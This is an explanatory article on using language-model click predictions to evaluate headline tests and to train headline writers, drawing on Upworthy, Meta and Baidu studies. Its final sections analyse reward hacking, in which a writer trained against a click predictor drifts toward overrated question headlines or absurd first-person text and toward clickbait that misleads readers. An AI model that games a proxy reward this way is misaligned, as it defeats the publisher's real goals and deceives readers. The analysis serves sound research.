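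Take a test of a question headline against a statement. Let W be 1 for the question and 0 for the statement, Y the click-through rate among real readers, Y* the rate the model predicts, and X other known facts such as the headline's length. The publisher wants the average effect of using the question,

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E means an average, Y(1) is the CTR with the question and Y(0) the CTR with the statement.

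If the predictions had the same distribution as real click-through rates, the publisher could simply use Y* in place of Y. Persson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and show that a weaker condition is enough. The publisher takes past tests that have both real clicks and model predictions, and fits a calibration function,

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*],

which gives the average real CTR of headlines with features x and predicted rate y*. Suppose past headlines with a prediction of 0.8% really averaged 1.2%, and those with a prediction of 1.0% averaged 1.8%. Calibration would then turn a predicted difference of 0.2 percentage points into 0.6. For new headlines, the publisher converts each prediction in this way and compares the averages:

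τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0].

This gives the real effect if two assumptions hold, surrogacy and comparability.

Surrogacy means that once we know a headline's predicted click rate (Y*) and the other facts about it (X), such as its length, knowing whether it is a question (W) does not help us predict clicks (Y). In symbols, Y ⊥ W | X, Y*, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The assumption fails if the model predicts 0.8% for both a question and a statement of the same length but readers click less on the question. Calibration converts both predictions to the same number, so it misses the difference.

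Comparability means that a given prediction corresponds to the same real CTR in the new test as in the old ones. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ P | X, Y*, where P marks whether the data come from past human tests or the new simulated one. Comparability fails if readers tire of a style after the publisher fits the formula. The past tests must also include headlines similar to the new ones, or the formula has to extrapolate.

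Randomness in the model's answers causes a separate problem. Persson and colleagues write each answer as θ + ε, where θ is the model's average answer for that headline and ε is noise. If the publisher calibrates by fitting a straight line, the noise flattens the line and multiplies the estimated effect by

R = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + σ²/K),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the average answers across headlines with the same X, σ² is the variance of the noise, and K is the number of answers averaged per headline. If the two variances are equal, one answer per headline gives R = 0.5 and ten give 0.91. Averaging does nothing about a systematic error, such as overrating questions, because that error is part of θ.

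### Did calibration close the gap at Upworthy?

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests, with ten GPT-4o-mini predictions per headline. They compared the two most-shown headlines in each test and kept only tests where exactly one was a question.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on CTR | Share of human effect | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.00116 | 100% | |
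| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −0.00045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.00056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.00072 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Random forest | −0.00079 | 68% | 1.2 |

Among real readers, phrasing the headline as a question was associated with a click-through rate 0.116 percentage points lower. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop less than half as large. Gradient-boosted trees, like random forests, can fit nonlinear relationships.

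With the random forest, this more flexible calibration cut the gap by about half, from 0.00072 to 0.00037, though Persson and colleagues write that it "closes the gap". The remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.0002 to +0.0010, so the data are consistent with either a perfect correction or one that misses most of the effect. The estimates also varied with the number of answers per headline. With about five, the gradient-boosted trees gave an effect of −0.0010, closer to the human figure than the −0.00072 they gave with ten.

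Some of the improvement may come from headline length rather than the language model. The calibration formulas also use the headline's length, the week of the test and the number of headlines in the test. Of these, only length can differ between two headlines in the same test. If Upworthy's questions were shorter than its statements, a formula could predict fewer clicks for the questions from length alone. Fitting the same formulas without GPT-4o-mini's predictions would show how much the model contributed.

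The uncorrected model's 39% is more likely to come from a systematic error than from noise in its answers, which is the paper's explanation. The shrinkage factor R applies to a fitted line, but the uncorrected estimate is a difference between average predictions, in which random errors should mostly cancel over 834 headlines. GPT-4o-mini may have missed part of the penalty for question marks, as other models did when asked, or its predictions may differ too little between headlines in general. Calibration can correct the second error by stretching the scale, but it can't separate headlines of the same length that have the same prediction.

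To check the formulas, Persson and colleagues fitted them to earlier tests and compared their predictions with the clicks in later ones. The linear formula's average prediction was off by 3.8 standard errors, while the two tree methods were within 1.6. This checks only the overall level of clicks, so a formula could pass and still get the difference between questions and statements wrong.

A model trained on clicks may be a better candidate than GPT-4o-mini. Persson and colleagues argue that surrogacy is most plausible for a model trained on the results of similar past experiments, but they didn't calibrate such a model. Spotify's blog post about the research, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, calls the Upworthy archive a near-ideal case for this method because the outcome is a simple click and all the versions are short texts. Changes to a site's layout or prices would be harder.

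### Agents that react too strongly

Simulated customers exaggerated the effects of marketing changes in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026). Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past comparisons of text, images and layouts from a large online store, which had measured click-through rate. They ran 1,000 agents per comparison, each with a persona based on a real customer from the original test, and each agent judged both versions. The agents' estimates missed the real effects by several times the size of a typical effect.

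This is compatible with the Upworthy result. Persson and colleagues averaged one effect over 417 tests, so predictions that were too high in some tests and too low in others would cancel out. Hut and Masoero measured the error in each test separately. The same model could predict too high in most tests and still underestimate the average effect of a question mark.

Hut and Masoero corrected the agents' predictions using customer behaviour from before each test. They hid each customer's earlier outcome, had the agent predict it for the existing version of the page, and fitted a curve from the predictions to the actual outcomes. They then applied the curve to the agents' answers about the test. On the 16 experiments where they tried this, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77, so the typical error was about nine times smaller.

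The reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds. With yes-or-no answers, the correction multiplies every difference in a test by the same number. It can shrink the predicted differences but, as long as that number is positive, can't change which version is predicted to win. Suppose 30% of agents click on the new banner and 20% on the old one, and the curve converts each simulated click to a probability of 3% and each non-click to 1%. The predicted rates become 1.6% and 1.4%, so a difference of 10 percentage points becomes 0.2. Because most real effects were small, forecasting no effect in every test would also have reduced the error a great deal. Hut and Masoero don't report that comparison.

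Before calibration, the agents predicted the right direction in 70% of the comparisons, or about 47 of 67, but Hut and Masoero conclude that this is not clear evidence that the agents could tell good changes from bad ones. Always predicting that the new version would win would have been right in 57%, or about 38. The real tests were also so noisy that repeating one would give the same direction only about 69% of the time.

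### Deciding about the next headline

An average effect doesn't settle which headline to run on a particular article. Questions lost on average at Upworthy, but some of them won. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, addresses the individual decision by treating each past test as one data point, with the change in a model's score on one side and the change in clicks on the other. If the two have moved together in past tests, the publisher can estimate the risk of acting on a new score without a test. The publisher adopts the new headline if

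P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X = x) ≤ α,

that is, if the chance that it doesn't increase clicks, given the observed score change x, is no more than a chosen limit such as 10%. If the chance that it does increase clicks is below the limit, the publisher drops it. Anything in between goes to a live test.

Predicting how a headline will affect clicks on a new story requires something different from surrogacy. Suppose headlines affect clicks only through their clarity, but clearer headlines attract readers to some stories and put them off others. A clarity score would then satisfy surrogacy within every test, but the publisher couldn't use a higher score to predict whether clicks will rise or fall on the next story.

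Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 Upworthy tests. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for noise, differences in this rating explained 2.3% of the variation in click effects. The rule required a rating 134 points higher to adopt a headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 to a live test. Both the ratings and the click effects were fairly precise, so noise wasn't the main problem.

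The result is weak evidence about predicted clicks, because the model rated clarity. Vaguer headlines often did better at Upworthy, so one would expect a weak relationship. Repeating the analysis with predictions from a model trained on clicks would be far more informative. Even a good score might not remove many tests, though. In Schultzberg's made-up example of a customer-support program, the score explains 60% of the variation in real effects. With a 10% risk limit, the rule leads to adopting 14% of changes and dropping 6% without a test, and the other 80% still need one.

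### Starting a test with imaginary impressions

Ye and colleagues keep the live test and use predictions to decide which headlines to show first. Their method, LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm), builds on bandit algorithms, which shift readers towards the better headlines during the test.

Their plain bandit calculates an upper confidence bound for each headline, which is its CTR so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and shows the headline with the highest bound. The margin shrinks as a headline gets more impressions, so a headline may be shown next because its CTR is high or because it has had few impressions.

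A plain bandit starts with no information about any headline. LOLA treats the predicted CTR as if it came from 1,000 earlier impressions, a number that Ye and colleagues chose by trying several values on past tests. A prediction of 1.2% counts as 12 imaginary clicks. For a headline with *c* real clicks from *n* real impressions and a predicted CTR of *m*, LOLA calculates two bounds:

U₁ = c/n + 0.08 √(ln t / n)

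U₂ = (c + 1000m)/(n + 1000) + 0.08 √(ln t / (n + 1000)),

where *t* counts the impressions in the whole test. U₁ uses only real clicks, and U₂ adds the imaginary ones. LOLA takes the smaller bound for each headline and then shows the headline for which this number is highest.

Suppose LOLA is choosing between two of the fracking headlines after 600 impressions, and the model has wrongly predicted that "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" is better. The predictions and clicks are invented.

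| Headline | Predicted CTR | Clicks from 300 impressions | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-Fracked | 1.2% | 2 | 1.83% | 1.64% |
| Yoko Ono | 0.9% | 4 | 2.50% | 1.56% |

U₂ is smaller for both headlines, so LOLA compares the U₂ values, which are 1.64% for "Un-Fracked" and 1.56% for the Yoko Ono headline. It shows "Un-Fracked", even though the Yoko Ono headline has twice as many clicks. A plain bandit would compare the U₁ values and show the Yoko Ono headline. If the next reader clicks, the bound for "Un-Fracked" rises from 1.64% to 1.71%. If not, it falls by only about 0.001 percentage points, and LOLA would switch headlines only after 78 impressions in a row without a click.

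Taking the smaller bound limits the damage when a prediction is much too high. Suppose a headline has a predicted click rate of 3% but gets only 5 clicks from its first 1,000 impressions, in a test with 2,000 impressions so far. U₂ is still 2.24%, but U₁ has dropped to 1.20%, so LOLA uses 1.20% and switches to another headline sooner. The rule doesn't help a good headline with a low prediction, such as the Yoko Ono headline in the table. Ye and colleagues think this matters less, because a test has only one best headline and usually several worse ones whose predictions could be too high.

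### How many more clicks?

Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with three alternatives. The "standard test" divides the first 20% of impressions equally among the headlines and gives the rest to the winner. The plain bandit ignores predictions. The third shows everyone the headline with the highest predicted CTR, without a test. The table shows LOLA's gain in total clicks over each.

| Impressions per headline | Over the standard test | Over the plain bandit | Over prediction alone |
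|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.69% | 6.95% | 0.09% |
| 200 | 8.16% | 4.98% | 1.78% |
| 400 | 5.76% | 3.96% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 5.08% | 2.23% | 5.02% |

With very few readers, nearly all of LOLA's advantage comes from the prediction, and the test adds nothing measurable. As the number of readers grows, real clicks contribute more and the plain bandit catches up with LOLA.

The standard test had little chance of finding the best headline in the shortest runs. With four headlines and 50 impressions per headline, it spends 40 of the 200 impressions on the comparison, ten per headline. At Upworthy's average CTR, a trial that small would end without a click more than half the time, so the choice of winner would be close to random. Even in the longest runs, each headline would get only about three clicks before the decision. Upworthy's real tests gave a typical headline about 3,100 impressions, so the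 table doesn't show how LOLA would compare with them.

Ye and colleagues simulated all the clicks in this comparison by treating each headline's recorded CTR in the archive as its true rate and generating random clicks at that rate. But some headlines had high recorded rates through luck. In the simulation, those headlines keep their high rates, so an algorithm that learns from clicks can find them, while a language model can't predict which headlines were lucky. This probably exaggerates LOLA's lead over prediction alone.

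The simulated click rates also never change. On a real site, an algorithm that moves readers from one headline to another during the day may make a headline look better only because more people saw it at a good hour. Upworthy's suspected cache fault could have had a similar effect.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, ran an experiment on a live service at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean online-comics company. They used a language model's analysis of user comments to set the starting estimates of another bandit algorithm, which chose the comments to recommend. The starting estimates helped most when only a small amount of real feedback had arrived. Recommending comments is a different task from choosing a headline, but the result suggests that LOLA's early advantage isn't only a product of simulated clicks.

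### Fewer readers for the same answer

Ye and colleagues also built a version of LOLA that tries to identify the best headline with as few impressions as possible, rather than to get more clicks during the test. Compared with a standard A/B test, it used 1.47% fewer impressions and succeeded 2.39 percentage points more often. A test counted as a success if every headline it returned had a CTR within half a percentage point of the best headline's, which is a wide margin when the average CTR is 1.35%.

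A publisher can also require less evidence when the clicks agree with a prediction and more when they don't. An ordinary test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% risk of a false result in each direction. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, analyse a test that divides this risk unequally. A publisher might allow 4% in the predicted direction and 1% in the other. A lead would then be significant at 1.75 standard errors for the predicted headline and 2.33 for its rival, instead of 1.96 for both. The Yoko Ono headline led the runner-up by 1.94 standard errors, which would have been significant only if the publisher had predicted before the test that it would win. The total risk of a false result stays at 5% even if the predictions are worthless.

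The benefit depends on how often the predictions are right. If a test is large enough to detect a certain difference 80% of the time, the 4% and 1% split would raise that to 85% after a correct prediction and lower it to 68% after a wrong one. With a predictor that is right in 70% of tests, the average is still 80%, so the publisher gains nothing. The best click-trained models are right on 87% of Upworthy's clearest pairs, which would raise the average to 83%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs would be lower.

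Benomar and colleagues also improve a method that uses predictions for individual people. If Ȳ is the average response of the people in the test, the basic method estimates the average for the whole audience as

Ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_test),

where f̄_all is the average prediction for a large group of people outside the test, f̄_test is the average prediction for those in it, and λ is larger when predictions track real responses more closely. If the test happens to include unusually keen people, their predictions will be above average too, and the formula corrects for this. In experiments with ratings of films, jokes, music and books, such corrections reduced the number of real responses needed. They would not have helped Upworthy, which had no profiles of its readers. With one prediction per headline for everybody, f̄_all and f̄_test are equal and the correction is zero.

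### What real readers still have to supply

Calibration needs past tests in which readers clicked on similar headlines. Spotify's blog post warns that a formula fitted to one version of a language model may stop working when the provider updates the model, so the publisher would need recent tests to refit or check it. Hut and Masoero's correction needs no earlier experiments, but it needs records of what individual customers did before the test. The researchers also already knew which customers had taken part, whereas for a future test someone would have to predict this. LOLA needs past tests to train the predictor and set the number of imaginary impressions, and it then needs real clicks on every new article.

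A publisher who has a calibrated prediction could confirm it with a small pilot test. Persson and colleagues express the total cost of a pilot with *n* readers as

n·c + N·ℓ·P(error > κ),

where *c* is the cost per pilot reader, *N* the number of readers who will see the chosen headline, ℓ the loss per reader from a wrong choice, and κ the smallest error in the estimated effect that matters. For headlines, *c* and ℓ are both a fraction of a click. If they are equal and 100,000 people will see the article, a pilot with 2,000 readers pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a harmful error by more than two percentage points. A popular article can therefore justify a pilot much more easily than one that few people will see.

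Predictions can also reduce the number of headlines that reach a test. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Letham and colleagues, 2026) observes that generative models can produce many plausible advertisements, so evaluating them has become the bottleneck. In *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, Spotify reports that only about 12% of its A/B tests end with a successful change going live, and recommends using model judgments before an experiment to choose what to test. A publisher could write twelve headlines, drop the eight with the lowest predictions and test the other four. Past tests with many headlines would show how often this discards the best one.

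Schultzberg points out that when a publisher drops or adopts headlines on a prediction alone, it stops collecting test clicks in those cases. If readers' tastes later change and high-scoring headlines begin to lose, the remaining tests may not show it. Schultzberg suggests running live tests on a random sample of these decisions.

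## How could predicted clicks be used to train a headline writer?

A publisher can use one language model's click predictions to improve the headlines another model writes. Without changing the writing model, the publisher can have it draft several headlines for a story and keep the one with the highest predicted click-through rate. The publisher can also train the writing model on the predictions, which changes every headline it writes afterwards.

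### Choosing the best of several drafts

Selecting among drafts doesn't change the writer, so it can only find headlines that the original model could already produce. The gain depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the predictor ranks them. Suppose the true CTRs of an article's drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with them. Publishing the highest-scoring of ten drafts would then raise the CTR by about 15% over a random draft, and publishing the highest-scoring of 100 would raise it by only about 25%.

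Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra built a system of this type for marketing emails in *Causal Alignment* (2024). According to Chicago Booth's *LLMs Across Industries*, a marketer enters a subject line or a key phrase, and a language model writes 50 to 100 alternatives. A predictive model scores each one from 0 to 1, discards those below 0.4 and shows the marketer the ten with the highest scores. The researchers tried the system on 36 email campaigns with 283 million impressions. Loghmani reports that its subject lines had a higher click-through rate than human-written ones.

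The success can't be attributed to the predictor alone, because Angelopoulos and colleagues had fine-tuned the writer on real clicks from past A/B tests before anyone ranked its drafts, and a person made the final choice.

### Training on preferred and rejected pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the writer's weights using pairs of headlines for the same article, one preferred and one rejected. From the fracking test, a publisher could take the Yoko Ono headline as preferred and the water supply headline as rejected. Training then minimises

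−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ),

where x is the article, y₊ the preferred headline and y₋ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the writer in training would produce headline y for the article, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original writer, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The expression gets smaller as the writer becomes more likely than the original to produce the Yoko Ono headline and less likely to produce the other. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the square bracket goes from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39. The constant β controls how far the writer moves from the original. With a small β, the bracket has to grow much larger before further increases have little effect on the expression.

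The pairs can come from past A/B tests, without a predictor. In the marketing conference slides *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) calls fine-tuning on A/B results the standard way to make a model write engaging text, because prompting alone does not typically work. The slides use data from Upworthy's archive. A related abstract, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that standard fine-tuning on test results also makes the model overuse hyperbole. A predictor is useful when the publisher wants pairs for articles it never tested. The headline writer drafts two headlines for each article, and the predictor, a model trained on clicks, marks the one it scores higher as preferred.

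### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for moving away

In reinforcement learning, the writer produces a batch of headlines and a reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes the high-scoring headlines more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated writer produces a new batch, and the process repeats throughout training.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, trained a headline writer in this way at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Their algorithm compares several outputs for the same article, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the three fracking headlines were such a group and their rewards were their real CTRs, the results would be −0.96 for the water supply headline, −0.41 for "Un-Fracked" and +1.38 for Yoko Ono. Training would push the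 writer away from the first two and towards the third. (In Baidu's system, each output is a whole list of headlines.)

A writer trained only to raise the score could drift into text that no editor would print. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward of headline y for article x, and E is the average over articles and over the headlines the writer produces. KL, which earlier measured the distance between two sets of click shares, here measures how far the writer has moved from the original. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the headlines that the trained writer produces. A headline that the original would almost never have written adds a lot to it.

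The best possible writer under this objective produces each headline with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose the original writer produces only the three fracking headlines, with the probabilities in the second column below. Each headline's reward is the log of the ratio of its CTR to the test's average CTR, so the three rewards are −0.34, −0.10 and +0.44.

| Headline | Original writer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
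|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 60% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Un-Fracked | 30% | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| Yoko Ono | 10% | 18% | 76% | 100% |

Lowering β moves the writer away from its original behavior and toward writing the top-scoring headline every time. KL divergence also measures the effect of selection. Choosing the best of n drafts shifts the distribution by a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten drafts and 3.6 for 100.

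The penalty helps preserve the original model's grammar, style and ability to stay on the subject, none of which a click predictor needs to check. But it measures how unusual a headline is for the original model, not whether it is true, so it does little to discourage misleading headlines that the original model would readily write.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from the same objective as reinforcement learning, so in principle it optimizes just as strongly. In practice, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of headline pairs. In reinforcement learning, the writer gets a score for every headline it generates, so it can find high-scoring headlines unlike any in the click records.

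### Why not let real readers give the reward?

Reinforcement learning has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, but no program can check whether a headline is good. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Meta researchers Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) argue that clicks come close to providing such a check for advertisements. In ordinary training on human preferences, a few paid raters compare two texts. When an ad runs on Facebook, thousands of people in effect rate it by clicking or not clicking. The researchers place this signal somewhere between human ratings and an automatic check.

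Collecting new clicks for every draft would be slow and expensive. According to Ye and colleagues, the average version in Upworthy's archive received 3,569 impressions. If a training run scored ten drafts for each of 10,000 articles, giving every draft that many impressions would take 357 million, about two-thirds of the total for all of Upworthy's tests over 27 months. Scoring the same 100,000 drafts with a fine-tuned GPT-4o would cost about $600 at the price Ye and colleagues paid for its predictions in 2024.

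Counting impressions overstates what a site loses by running a live test, because readers also click during tests. The fracking test, for example, lost Upworthy only about 32 clicks. If that were typical, testing 100,000 drafts three at a time would lose about a million clicks, which is still a lot for a site whose tests drew 8.2 million in total.

The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the lost clicks, because the writer can't be updated until its scores arrive. If each of 1,000 updates required half an hour of testing on readers, about as long as The New York Times runs a headline test, training would take three weeks without a break. Readers would also see all the bad drafts from early in training. A predictor returns scores in seconds without showing the drafts to anyone, but someone must first collect enough clicks to train it.

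### Meta's advertisements

Meta has tried this approach on real people. Its Text Generation tool suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The tool's first models were trained to imitate example ads. Jiang and colleagues trained a new one, AdLlama, with reinforcement learning on predicted clicks.

The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written texts. Both texts in a pair had run in the same ad, with the same image and target audience, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a reward model to predict each text's CTR separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

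Even the better reward model picked the text with the higher CTR in only about 57% of new pairs. This can't be compared directly with the 87% on Upworthy's clearest pairs, because Jiang and colleagues don't describe dropping pairs with similar CTRs. At a CTR of 3%, 2,000 impressions produce about 60 clicks, so chance would decide many of the winners. Meta's system also optimises which text it shows while an ad is running. If it showed the two texts to different kinds of people, some of the difference in clicks came from the audience rather than the wording.

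A reward model this weak can still be useful because training averages over very many texts. If predicted and observed CTRs follow bell curves, pair accuracy equals ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation. An accuracy of 57% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.22. Using such a predictor to choose among drafts would capture roughly a fifth of the gain from a perfect one.

The training objective added a length penalty to the formula above because the writer tended to write text that was too long. The click-trained headline models also scored long headlines too high, so a publisher might need the same penalty.

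Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the latest imitation model for ten weeks in 2024. CTR was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain could be very small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions may also explain part of the higher CTR, since Meta's system had more to choose from. Because both groups had a model, the test doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

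### Baidu's headlines

Baidu's experiment is closer to news headlines. The company runs a feed of articles and videos with about 100 million daily users. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines with clearly different CTRs, then trained a writer with 14 billion weights against it, with a KL penalty. The reward also included a score for differing from the editor's headline, a bonus for variety and a check that the headline matched the content. (When they left out this check, predicted clicks went up and accuracy collapsed.)

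The live system had a second part that learned from readers' clicks. A bandit algorithm first spread impressions over the generated headlines and the editor's original, and a model trained on the resulting clicks then chose a headline for each reader. The table shows changes relative to using only the editors' headlines.

| System | CTR | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Writer trained to imitate high-CTR headlines | −1.50% | not reported |
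| The same writer, with a bandit | +1.37% | +0.33% |
| Writer trained on predicted clicks, with a bandit | +2.28% | +0.60% |
| The same writer, with the full selector | +2.57% | +0.87% |

Adding a bandit to the imitation writer raised CTR by 2.9 percentage points. Replacing that writer with one trained on predicted clicks added another 0.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting real readers choose among the drafts. Chen and colleagues did not run the second writer without a selector, so its headlines might have done worse than the editors' if Baidu had published them directly. They also give no confidence intervals.

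### Rewards that don't come from clicks

Training a headline writer against a learned score predates today's chatbots. *Clickbait?* (2019) used reinforcement learning to write sensational headlines. Its reward model learned from headlines that had attracted many comments, used as sensational examples, and headlines from a summarising program, used as plain ones. Because all the plain examples were machine-written, the score may partly have measured whether a headline looked human-written.

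*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) steers a language model while it writes, without retraining it. One guide model pushes the text towards engaging wording and another pushes it away from clickbait. The second guide was trained on clickbait that a language model wrote by rewriting ordinary headlines, so it penalises that model's imitation of clickbait.

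Sirsat and colleagues suggest using CTR as a reward for a headline writer, but only as future work. There seems to be no published study that trains a headline writer on the answers of a persona panel or a model asked to judge headlines. Such training would be easy to set up, because the generic-reader prompt that Maiorano used already asks for a click likelihood between 0 and 1, which could serve as the reward unchanged. A publisher with no click records could start immediately.

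Ties would be a problem for such a reward, and they were common when Gemini answered as the generic reader. When all the drafts in a group get the same reward, none is above average, so an algorithm like Baidu's can't learn which to prefer. The persona panel rarely tied, but it was worse at picking winners. Loghmani also warns that a model trained on another model's feedback may inherit that model's limitations.

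### What would a perfect click predictor leave out?

A reward model can mispredict clicks, and clicks can be a poor measure of what readers get from an article. Improving the predictor reduces only the first error. A headline writer trained against a perfect click predictor would learn to write whatever gets clicks, even if that means promising things the article doesn't contain.

Facebook ran into this problem while Upworthy's tests were still going on. In August 2014 it announced that its news feed would show fewer "click-baiting" posts, which it described as links whose headlines urge people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got many clicks, so Facebook's software had been showing them to more people. When Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before they clicked. Facebook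 said it would also look at how long people spent reading after a click, because those who came straight back probably hadn't found something worthwhile.

A defender of clicks can reply that surveys are less reliable. People may say they want informative headlines because it sounds sensible, then click on something else. For this reason, Jung and An check their models against clicks rather than stated preferences. A click takes a little of the reader's time and needs no justification, so it can reveal an interest in celebrities or gruesome crimes that the reader would not admit to. An editor who trusted only surveys might publish informative headlines that few readers open.

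This is a good argument against relying on surveys, but people click before they have read the article, so a click shows interest in what the headline seems to offer and doesn't measure value. Facebook's other measure, time spent after clicking, is also based on behaviour, but it is recorded after the reader has seen what the article contains.

In the Baidu experiment, clicks rose by about 3.4% (CTR rose by 2.57% and impressions by 0.79%), while dwell time rose by only 0.87%. Chen and colleagues argue that their headlines are not mere clickbait because dwell time rose along with CTR, but they don't define dwell time. If it is the total time users spent reading, the average click led to about 2.4% less reading than before. That could mean more disappointed readers, or just more readers with a mild interest in the subject.

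*What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, from the headline-testing company Chartbeat, gives more encouraging figures. It counts "engaged clicks", where the visitor then reads actively for a sustained period. In the first half of 2025, winning headlines written with AI help raised CTR by 55% on average and engaged clicks by 68%. In tests without AI, winners raised CTR by 50% and engaged clicks by 54%. So headlines that attract more clicks can also attract more engaged readers. But newsrooms themselves chose which stories to use AI on and labelled the headlines, and Chartbeat sells an AI headline tool. An average over winners also can't show how often a headline drew more clicks but fewer engaged ones.

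There is even less evidence on trust and return visits. Chen and colleagues report neither, although the rise in impressions might mean that people used the feed slightly more. Sales are the missing outcome for Meta's advertisers. Jiang and colleagues say that CTR is a proxy for purchases per impression, which are too rare to give a clear signal. If 2% of people who clicked bought something, an ad text with 60 clicks would lead to about one sale.

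Clicks also don't measure how a headline affects people who don't click. At Upworthy, more than 98% of impressions ended without a click. Some people never scrolled as far as the headline, but others read it and moved on. They may have learned something true from it, or been misled and never seen the article that might have corrected it. A click predictor gives the headline the same score in either case.

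A publisher that records reading time, which Upworthy's archive lacks, could instead train its reward model on clicks that lead to sustained reading. But reading time has its own bias, since a headline that fully answers the reader's question gets no click and therefore no reading time.

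## Which errors grow when a writer is trained against the predictor?

If a model scores question headlines slightly too high, a publisher who uses it to choose between two finished headlines will run a few too many questions. But if the publisher trains a writer on the model's scores, the writer may end up phrasing almost every headline as a question.

A proxy error is a difference between what a score measures and what a publisher wants it to measure. When a writer is trained on predicted clicks, such errors can arise because the predictor misjudges what readers click on, because the training data contain chance patterns, or because headlines can attract clicks through qualities the publisher doesn't want.

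### Choosing the best of n drafts

A simple model shows how errors grow with selection. It is an illustration and uses no real headlines. A writer produces n drafts for a story, and each draft has a true appeal (the CTR it would settle at) and a predicted score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average draft, and suppose they follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. Drafts with a score of s then have an average true appeal of r × s, so publishing the highest-scoring draft raises true appeal by

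r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

Opus 5.5 picked the winner in 72% of pairs when asked, which would imply an r of about 0.64 under the formula that links pair accuracy to correlation, ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is probably too high, because Jung and An kept only the clearest pair from each test. Under the same statistical model, a predictor with an r of only 0.4 would pick the better of two random drafts 63% of the time, but would be right about 73% of the time when choosing between the best and worst of four. Luck in the recorded clicks lowers the estimate of r, but clear pairs contain less of it. One writer's drafts may also resemble each other more than Upworthy's competing headlines did, which would make them harder to rank.

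The table shows the gain for both values of r. For the last column, suppose that 20% of the drafts are questions and that the predictor scores questions 0.2 standard deviations higher than statements.

| Drafts | Gain in true appeal, r = 0.64 | Gain in true appeal, r = 0.4 | Share of chosen drafts that are questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 26% |
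| 100 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 29% |

The share of headlines phrased as questions rises even if questions lower clicks, as they did at Upworthy. The headlines' true appeal rises too, because the predictor is right about enough other things to outweigh the harm from the questions. A publisher who watched only the click-through rate would see it improve and miss the error.

### When would true appeal fall?

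In this model, each increase in selection brings a smaller gain in true appeal, but never a loss as long as r is positive, because a higher score then means a better headline on average. Appeal can fall only if the drafts with the highest scores are worse than those with moderately high scores.

The most likely cause of growing errors is text unlike the headlines the predictor learned from. For example, Upworthy headlines with "I", "me" or "my" tended to win, and a predictor trained on clicks learns this. If no editor wrote a headline with six of these words, the predictor can't learn from the click records that readers would find it ridiculous, and might score it higher than any real headline. A writer without this training almost never drafts such a headline, so even choosing among 100 drafts is unlikely to produce one. Reinforcement learning can lead the writer to it in small steps, because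 each additional "I" earns a slightly higher reward.

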